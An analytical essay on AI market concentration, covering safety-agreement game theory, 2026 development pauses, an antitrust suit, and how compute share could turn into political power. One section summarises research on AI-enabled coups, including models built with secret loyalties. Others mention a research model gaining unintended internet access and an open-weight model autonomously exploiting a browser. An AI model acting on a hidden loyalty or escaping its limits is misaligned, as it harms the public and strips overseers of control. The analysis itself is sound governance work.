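An example with invented payoffs shows how these work together. Two developers get 8 each if both are careful and 2 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the other gets 6. Let p be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful has the higher expected payoff if 8p is more than 6p + 2(1 − p), which means p must be above one half. If a careful developer with a careless rival gets 1 instead of 0, p only has to be above one third. Limiting the damage from a broken promise can therefore reduce how much trust the developers need.

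Trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. If an agreement works only when every developer keeps it, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, a developer with one rival can be 90% confident that its rival will keep the agreement. With four rivals, the chance that all of them will keep it is 66%, and with seven it is 48%.

Price-fixing becomes easier in the same way. Let n equal firms share a monopoly profit, and let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next period. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once and earns nothing afterwards. Staying in the cartel pays if

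1/(n × (1 − δ)) ≥ 1, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms can sustain the cartel if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5, while eight firms need a δ of at least 0.875. A concentrated industry is therefore better able to keep a promise about safety, but also to keep prices high. Regular meetings about safety could help firms coordinate on prices.

Competition law exists partly because customers often benefit when companies don't cooperate, as in a price war. Askell and colleagues argue that a race to cut precautions is different, because the public loses as well. They add that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete in research. That is true of a common standard for testing models, but not of an agreement to slow research down, because that would limit competition in research.

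An agreement to slow AI development would leave customers paying more than they otherwise would. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models has been falling by about half each year. If the agreement made prices take two years to halve, they would fall by 29% in the first year instead of 50%, and customers would end that year paying 41% more for a given quality. Whether that is too much depends on how much danger the slowdown removes, which a court would find much harder to estimate.

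Checking compliance creates another difficulty. Developers would have to reveal how much computing power they use for research, or let an outsider inspect it. That information would also make it easier for developers to enforce collusion among themselves, and in a very decisive race two rivals could learn from it that they are nearly level.

Gan considers an alternative in which every developer publishes its findings immediately. In the model, no one could then get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace a common rule would set. The actual effect would be weaker because publication involves delays, companies keep some results private and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

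### Pauses and conditional promises

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026, while it and Anthropic were alternating in the lead. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (Axios, August 2026) reported a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, announced on 18 August. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. A research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

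These pauses show that competition doesn't rule out stopping, but they set developers back only slightly. Eleven days of lost progress is about 0.4 points at Epoch AI's long-run rate of 14 points a year, or about 0.9 points at the faster rate between June and November 2026. That could decide which of two nearly level developers is ahead on a given day, but it is small compared with a 5-point lead. A six-month pause would have been a much harder test of whether developers will stop despite competition.

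Some safety policies refer to competitors directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause.

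Such a clause limits what a careful developer loses if others are careless, which is one of the conditions on Askell and colleagues' list. It could also discourage a rival from lowering its standards, since the rival would gain less by doing so. But one careless developer could lead all the others to lower their standards. If each developer has a 10% chance of a serious lapse in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one lapse is 19% with two developers and 41% with five. More competitors would therefore trigger these clauses more often, even if each company were as careful as before.

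### The call for pacing and the lawsuit

In July 2026, senior staff from several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (title given in Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between developers, or at least enabled them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

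Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that an agreement to slow progress reduces the value of paid subscriptions, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, but object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs don't oppose asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

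*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Four companies endorsed the same idea on one day, which may mean that they had an agreement or that each was responding to a widely read essay. The court would need evidence that the companies committed to something, and the public statements alone seem weak evidence of that.

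The plaintiffs would prefer each company to decide for itself, but this works poorly in Gan's model. If one of three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. This supports collective action, but either a law or a private agreement could provide it.

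The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, does not address the speed of AI development. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, an independent board committee and regular meetings to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed because each developer still gains as much from speeding up, though better safety work could lower the risk somewhat.

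Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from the Trump administration. Law360 describes the exemption as broad, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one. The suspicion is hard to test. If only the leaders slowed down, outsiders would catch up, so the leaders would want a rule that binds everyone whether they cared about safety or market share.

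Smaller steps may not need an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), a practising lawyer argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which courts judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Courts do not apply this test to price-fixing. Mills reports that a bill Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would exempt developers that share information about threats, a much narrower exemption than one allowing them to slow down together.

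In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber, a business group, chose the contributors, so their answers don't measure opinion in the profession. Guidance would work well for shared testing standards. It would help less with a joint limit on how fast companies develop new capabilities, because they would still risk private lawsuits like the one in September.

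### Whether competition was the cause

None of these events shows how much concentration affects safety. The staff statement is direct evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure from rivals, though a company also has an interest in blaming its rivals for its own choices. OpenAI's pauses followed particular failures, and nobody can observe whether it would have paused for longer with fewer competitors. Researchers also have only one frontier AI industry to study. The index for the computing power that five developers use hardly changed during 2025, so researchers have almost no variation to compare with changes in behaviour.

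Evidence on the lead would be easier to collect, because the lead changes several times a year. If developers published how long they tested each model before release, researchers could check whether testing gets shorter after a rival moves ahead, and whether the effect is stronger when the gap is small. They would still have to account for other reasons for shorter testing, such as better tools or a model that differs little from the previous one.

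## From market concentration to concentrated power

Market power lets a company charge customers more than its costs. Political power lets a person or organisation make other people, institutions or governments do what they otherwise wouldn't, or stop them from doing what they would. A company can have one without the other. For example, a developer with 80% of paid chatbot subscriptions may be unable to raise its price because subscribers would leave. A developer with 3% of the market could greatly influence a government whose tax office or air defences ran on its models.

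There are at least four routes from a strong position in AI to political power, and a different share matters for each.

| Route | Share that matters | Does an HHI of the market capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | The largest firm's share of what the industry gains from a policy | Partly |
| Dependence of governments | One supplier's share of a government's essential work | Hardly at all |
| Keeping the best models for internal use | A developer's share of the best capability, including unreleased models | No, and it can move the wrong way |
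| Seizing power with AI labour | The share of AI labour that one small group directs | No, though shares of computing power help |

### Lobbying

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, argues that market power gives a company the means to seek political power and a greater need for it, since a very profitable company has more to lose from a hostile government. He describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which money buys political influence and that influence brings in more money.

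His clearest example is the East India Company, which was founded in 1600 and granted a 15-year monopoly on trade, which lasted 233 years. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's stockholders bought enough of the new firm's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and got its monopoly back.

Concentration also makes it easier to pay for lobbying. Suppose a new rule would be worth $1 billion to an industry and a campaign for it would cost $100 million. In an industry of 20 equal firms, each would gain $50 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. A firm that got 12% of the benefit would gain $120 million, enough to justify paying for the whole campaign. The HHI rises with such concentration, but the largest firm's share shows more directly whether any firm would act alone.

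The HHI also doesn't measure an industry's size. Between the end of 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew from $30 billion to about $105 billion, giving them far more money to spend on politics. Over the same period, the index for the two companies fell by about 500 points.

Money may not be the main constraint, though. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, about 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales thinks companies can spend so little because the public is a disorganised opponent, and because officials hope for well-paid jobs later. A promise of a future job is worth more from a company that is likely to survive. He therefore recommends looking at what companies get from governments instead of what they spend. One study he cites found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. That fits his argument,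 although banks that lobby may differ from others in ways that also affect enforcement.

### Governments that depend on a supplier

An index for the whole market can hide a customer's complete dependence on one supplier. Suppose five developers each have 20% of the market, and each of a government's five ministries uses a different one for all its work. The index is 2,000 for the market but 10,000 for each ministry. How much power this gives a supplier depends on how long its ministry would need to switch to another, which no index of shares measures.

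The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is an early test of whether AI companies or governments have more power. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

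Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August 2026 a judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

In this case the customer had a lot of power over the supplier. The department could restrict Claude partly because other companies sell capable models. Competition between developers therefore limits what any one of them can demand of a government, including restrictions on how it uses AI. If each developer independently had a 50% chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance, a government with one possible supplier would face a refusal half the time. With four possible suppliers, all of them would refuse only about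 6% of the time. Whether a lower HHI protects citizens therefore depends on whether the company or the government is the greater threat to them.

### Keeping the best models

A developer can use its best model for its own research, or offer it only to customers it chooses. An HHI based on sales can then fall while the developer's power grows.

Suppose three developers sell 50, 30 and 20 units of AI services, which gives an index of 3,800. The leader then moves half the chips that serve its customers to internal work, and its sales fall to 25. The shares become 33, 40 and 27%, and the index drops to about 3,420. The leader now ranks second by sales, although it still has all its chips and is doing more research than before. An index based on each developer's share of the computing power used, including for internal work, would not have changed.

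A private lead in capability becomes political power only if the developer can use it, for example to find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems or to improve its next model faster than rivals can. Choosing who gets early access is also a form of influence. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, it in effect decided who could secure their software first. Limiting access may have been the responsible decision, but few private companies are in a position to make decisions of this kind.

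### Replacing the people whose cooperation rulers need

The most extreme route is an outright seizure of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove a safeguard against this. Until now, anyone taking over a country by force has needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might be able to seize power with almost no help from other people.

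This safeguard can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each person involved in a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs ten people then has a 90% chance of staying secret, one that needs 100 has a 37% chance, and one that needs 1,000 has almost none. Replacing those 1,000 people with copies of an AI model would remove the safeguard, because the copies would probably all refuse or all obey.

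Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. AI systems in an army or a government could be loyal to its leader instead of the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model before others adopt it. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities that would help in a coup, such as cyberattacks, weapons design and strategic planning. Nobody has yet seized power this way, and the argument depends on AI that can replace people in a very wide range of jobs.

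An HHI calculated across companies is almost useless for measuring this danger, because it doesn't depend on who gives the orders within each company. Five equal companies, each run by one person without any oversight, have an HHI of 2,000, far below the 10,000 of a monopolist that answers to several independent bodies. If a model has a secret loyalty, what matters is its share of the work in the army and other institutions that could stop a coup.

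Shares of computing power are more useful, because computing power limits how many copies of a model anyone can run. A group with a slightly worse model and ten times as many chips may have the stronger workforce.

### A projection to 80%

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI offers what it calls a naive illustration of where this could lead. It starts the two developers at 20% and lets their computing power grow fourfold a year while the world total triples. Their combined share after t years is then

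S = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It passes 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. Epoch AI gives no index for this scenario, but one is easy to calculate if the two developers are the same size. Each has half of S, so together they contribute 2 × (S/2)² = S²/2 points. The last column gives the highest possible index if no other user is bigger than either of them.

| Years | Combined share | Share of each | HHI if all other users are tiny | Highest possible HHI |
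|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 26.7% | 13.3% | 356 | 1,289 |
| 2 | 35.6% | 17.8% | 632 | 1,704 |
| 2.5 | 41.1% | 20.5% | 843 | 2,006 |
| 3 | 47.4% | 23.7% | 1,124 | 2,274 |
| 4 | 63.2% | 31.6% | 1,998 | 3,024 |
| 5 | 84.3% | 42.1% | 3,552 | 3,799 |

If the other users each have a tiny share, the two developers have more than half the world's AI computing power after 3.2 years, when the index is only 1,250. The index reaches the 1,800 threshold in year 3.8, when the two developers have 60%.

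The result is very sensitive to the two growth rates. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, not threefold. The developers' growth may also slow. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and its computing power about 3.3-fold, assuming the same improvement in chips as before.

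| Yearly growth of the two developers | Yearly growth of the world total | Combined share after five years | HHI if all other users are tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 84% | 3,552 |
| 4-fold | 3.3-fold | 52% | 1,369 |
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 32% | 519 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | Passes 100% after 3.4 years | – |

The last row is impossible, but it isn't arbitrary. The computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, growth in the world total will fall towards the same rate. The two developers would then have to grow more slowly because too few chips would be left for them to take.

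Even the original projection reaches this limit. The two developers' growth equals 30% of all the computing power added in the world in the first year and 95% in the fifth, and it would exceed 100% in the sixth.

A shortage of money could stop the trend sooner. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if that spending more than doubled every year, even allowing for cheaper computing power. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. OpenAI's flat revenue this autumn, if it lasts, would make such spending harder to finance.

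The two developers rent most of their chips, so they might own very little computing power even if they account for 80% of model use, and the chips' owners could refuse to renew their contracts. This dependence would limit the developers' political power but give the owners more.

### One country or many companies

Computing power is much more concentrated by country than by company. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Those two shares alone give an index of 5,284, and including other countries could raise it to at most 5,448 if none has a larger share than China.

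These estimates come from customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so trade data show where most of them go, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. According to the same report, the estimated US share was 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the world's chips by number, far more than its 10% of computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful. The figures include chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

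Counting chips by the nationality of their owners gives different national shares from counting them by location, because companies also build data centres abroad. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, all American, together owned about 78% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI, which is less than any one of the top US hyperscalers owned. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which could be roughly a third of China's total.

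The ownership index for individual companies was 1,231 to 1,324. Treating the seven American companies as one owner raises it to at least 6,084. Whether it is reasonable to group them this way depends on how far the US government can make them act together.

The US government can clearly stop American companies from doing some things. US export controls are one reason for China's low share, and no American company can decide on its own to ignore them. In deciding who may buy the best chips, the United States is close to a single holder of power.

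Making companies do something is harder than restricting them. The Defense Department could restrict the use of Claude but didn't get Anthropic to accept its terms, and a court struck down one of the department's two designations. As long as courts can rule against the government and companies can refuse a contract, counting seven companies as one overstates the government's control. Counting them as one would be more accurate in a war, or under a government that ignored its courts.

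Anthropic describes Chinese AI labs as being under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter limits on their access to chips, so it has an interest in describing them this way. But a Chinese company would plausibly find it harder than an American one to refuse its government. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that its "China" category doesn't mean government ownership.

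An HHI also cannot represent cases where several countries have power over the same AI resources. Suppose an American company runs a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, using machines that depend on Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers. The Emirates can cut off its electricity, the United States can block its next shipment of chips, and the Netherlands or Taiwan could stop the production of new ones. Each government can block the data centre's growth, so dividing it into national shares that add up to 100% makes little sense. Akimitsu cites work by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how states use such positions to deny others access or to gather information that passes through the systems they control.

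Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put most weight on where data centres are, arguing that the countries hosting them will shape who controls AI and how people use it. They consider the US lead fragile. In their financial model, the United States and the Emirates are the most attractive places to build, but a one-year delay in construction would drop the United States to fifth. The model estimates returns to investors, so it predicts where data centres will be built but doesn't measure how much power a host gains.

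### The case for having few developers

A world with few developers has advantages. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, governments can block access to chips, its quantity is easy to measure, and a handful of suppliers dominate key steps in making chips. These features can help governments see who is building powerful AI, direct computing power towards useful projects and enforce rules.

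Having few developers helps in a similar way. A regulator with 60 inspectors can assign 20 to each developer if there are three developers, but only three to each if there are 20. With fewer companies, there are also fewer places from which a spy could steal a dangerous model. But Sastry and colleagues' argument is mainly about chips, and a market can have few chip suppliers and many developers, so someone can accept their case for governing computing power without wanting fewer developers.

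Wide access to capable models also creates risks. Bogaart and colleagues describe experiments in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. It broke into six recent versions without human help, for about $1,000 each. The web pages it built for the attacks could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. The researchers worked offline and couldn't repeat the result with Chrome, but anyone can download the same model. Its developer can't withdraw downloaded copies, whereas a company that runs a closed model can block a customer.

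Another argument against worrying about concentration is that rivals already keep the leaders in check. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American frontier developers lead Chinese ones by only six to nine months, despite the United States having about seven times as much computing power. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) credits China's open approach with helping its developers stay close to the frontier despite having few chips. People have published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. If a leading developer tried to use its position to control what people can say or do with AI, many could switch to an open-weight model.

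These arguments partly conflict. GLM-5.3 helps to check the leaders because anyone can use it, but that also makes it dangerous. Supporters of open models have to accept more cyberattacks in return for a stronger check on the leaders, and supporters of concentration have to accept the opposite trade-off.

Followers are also a weaker check on political power than on prices. A model that is six months behind may be good enough for almost every paying customer, but a group trying to seize power might need the lead for only a few weeks. And a free copy of a model doesn't come with the chips to run it. A group with seven times as much computing power as another can run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model.

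### When the overseer is captured

Regulating a few developers is safer only if the regulator does its job. Concentration makes it possible for the regulator to watch every developer, but it also means the developers have a single office to influence. They will often know more than the regulator about their own models, and they may be the companies its staff would most like to work for next. Zingales describes how the chemical company DuPont contaminated a water supply and delayed liability for more than 30 years by using trade secret law to hide information.

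The government could also misuse the regulator. An agency with the power to switch off any large data centre could use that power against a president's opponents. Zingales argues for a balance in which the state is strong enough to enforce rules against companies but not strong enough to seize what it likes from them.

Sastry and colleagues warn that their own proposals could centralise power. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls periodically and attaching legal safeguards to all of them. They also discuss multiparty control, which would require several parties to agree before anyone could start a risky training run.

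Suppose there is a 10% chance that an interest group captures any given overseer. If one overseer decides alone, the group gets its way 10% of the time. If three independent overseers decide by majority, the group needs to capture two of them, and the chance of that is 2.8%. If all three must agree, the chance falls to 0.1%, but a single captured overseer can then block a useful project, and there is a 27% chance that at least one is captured. These figures hold only if the overseers are independent. A company that can influence one of them through campaign donations or future jobs may be able to influence all three.

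Multiparty control also reduces the conflict between security and dispersed power. Keeping a dangerous model in only a few well-guarded data centres would reduce the risk of theft, and several independent bodies could control those centres jointly to reduce the risk that a small group uses the model to seize power. This would be difficult to set up because the companies and governments that now have sole control would need to give some of it up.

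### The largest share as a warning

The largest single share is probably a better warning of concentrated political power than the HHI, because the index can fall while one developer pulls ahead. Suppose four developers use 30, 30, 30 and 10% of the world's computing power, for an index of 2,800. If one developer later has 40% and four others have 15% each, the index falls to 2,500, even though the largest developer now has more than twice as much computing power as any other.

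The index also rises slowly at first when a small developer grows quickly. A developer that goes from 5% to 10% adds only 75 points through its own share. Going from 10% to 20% adds 300, and going from 20% to 40% adds 1,200. Most of the increase therefore comes late, when the developer may already be hard to stop.

The faster a developer's share of the world's AI computing power grows, the less time a government has to respond. Suppose a government wants a new law in force before any developer's share reaches half, and the law will take three years. If the leading developer's share grows by a third each year, as in Epoch AI's projection, the government must start when that share is 21%. If the share doubles each year, it must start at only 6%. A rule that starts the process at 21% would therefore come too late in the second case.

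Growth rates can also cause false alarms. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If it had kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would have reached about $150 billion by the end of July, but it was reportedly $65 billion. A regulator should therefore look at growth over several periods and ask whether there are enough chips and money for it to continue.

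The largest share can also understate the risk, since two developers with 40% each could act together, as could the companies of one country. A regulator would need to watch their combined share as well. It would also need figures that developers don't usually publish, especially how much computing power they use internally and how much of a government's essential work runs on their models. No one knows what share of either would be enough to dominate a country. A small share of the world's chips could be enough if the country's army depended on those chips.
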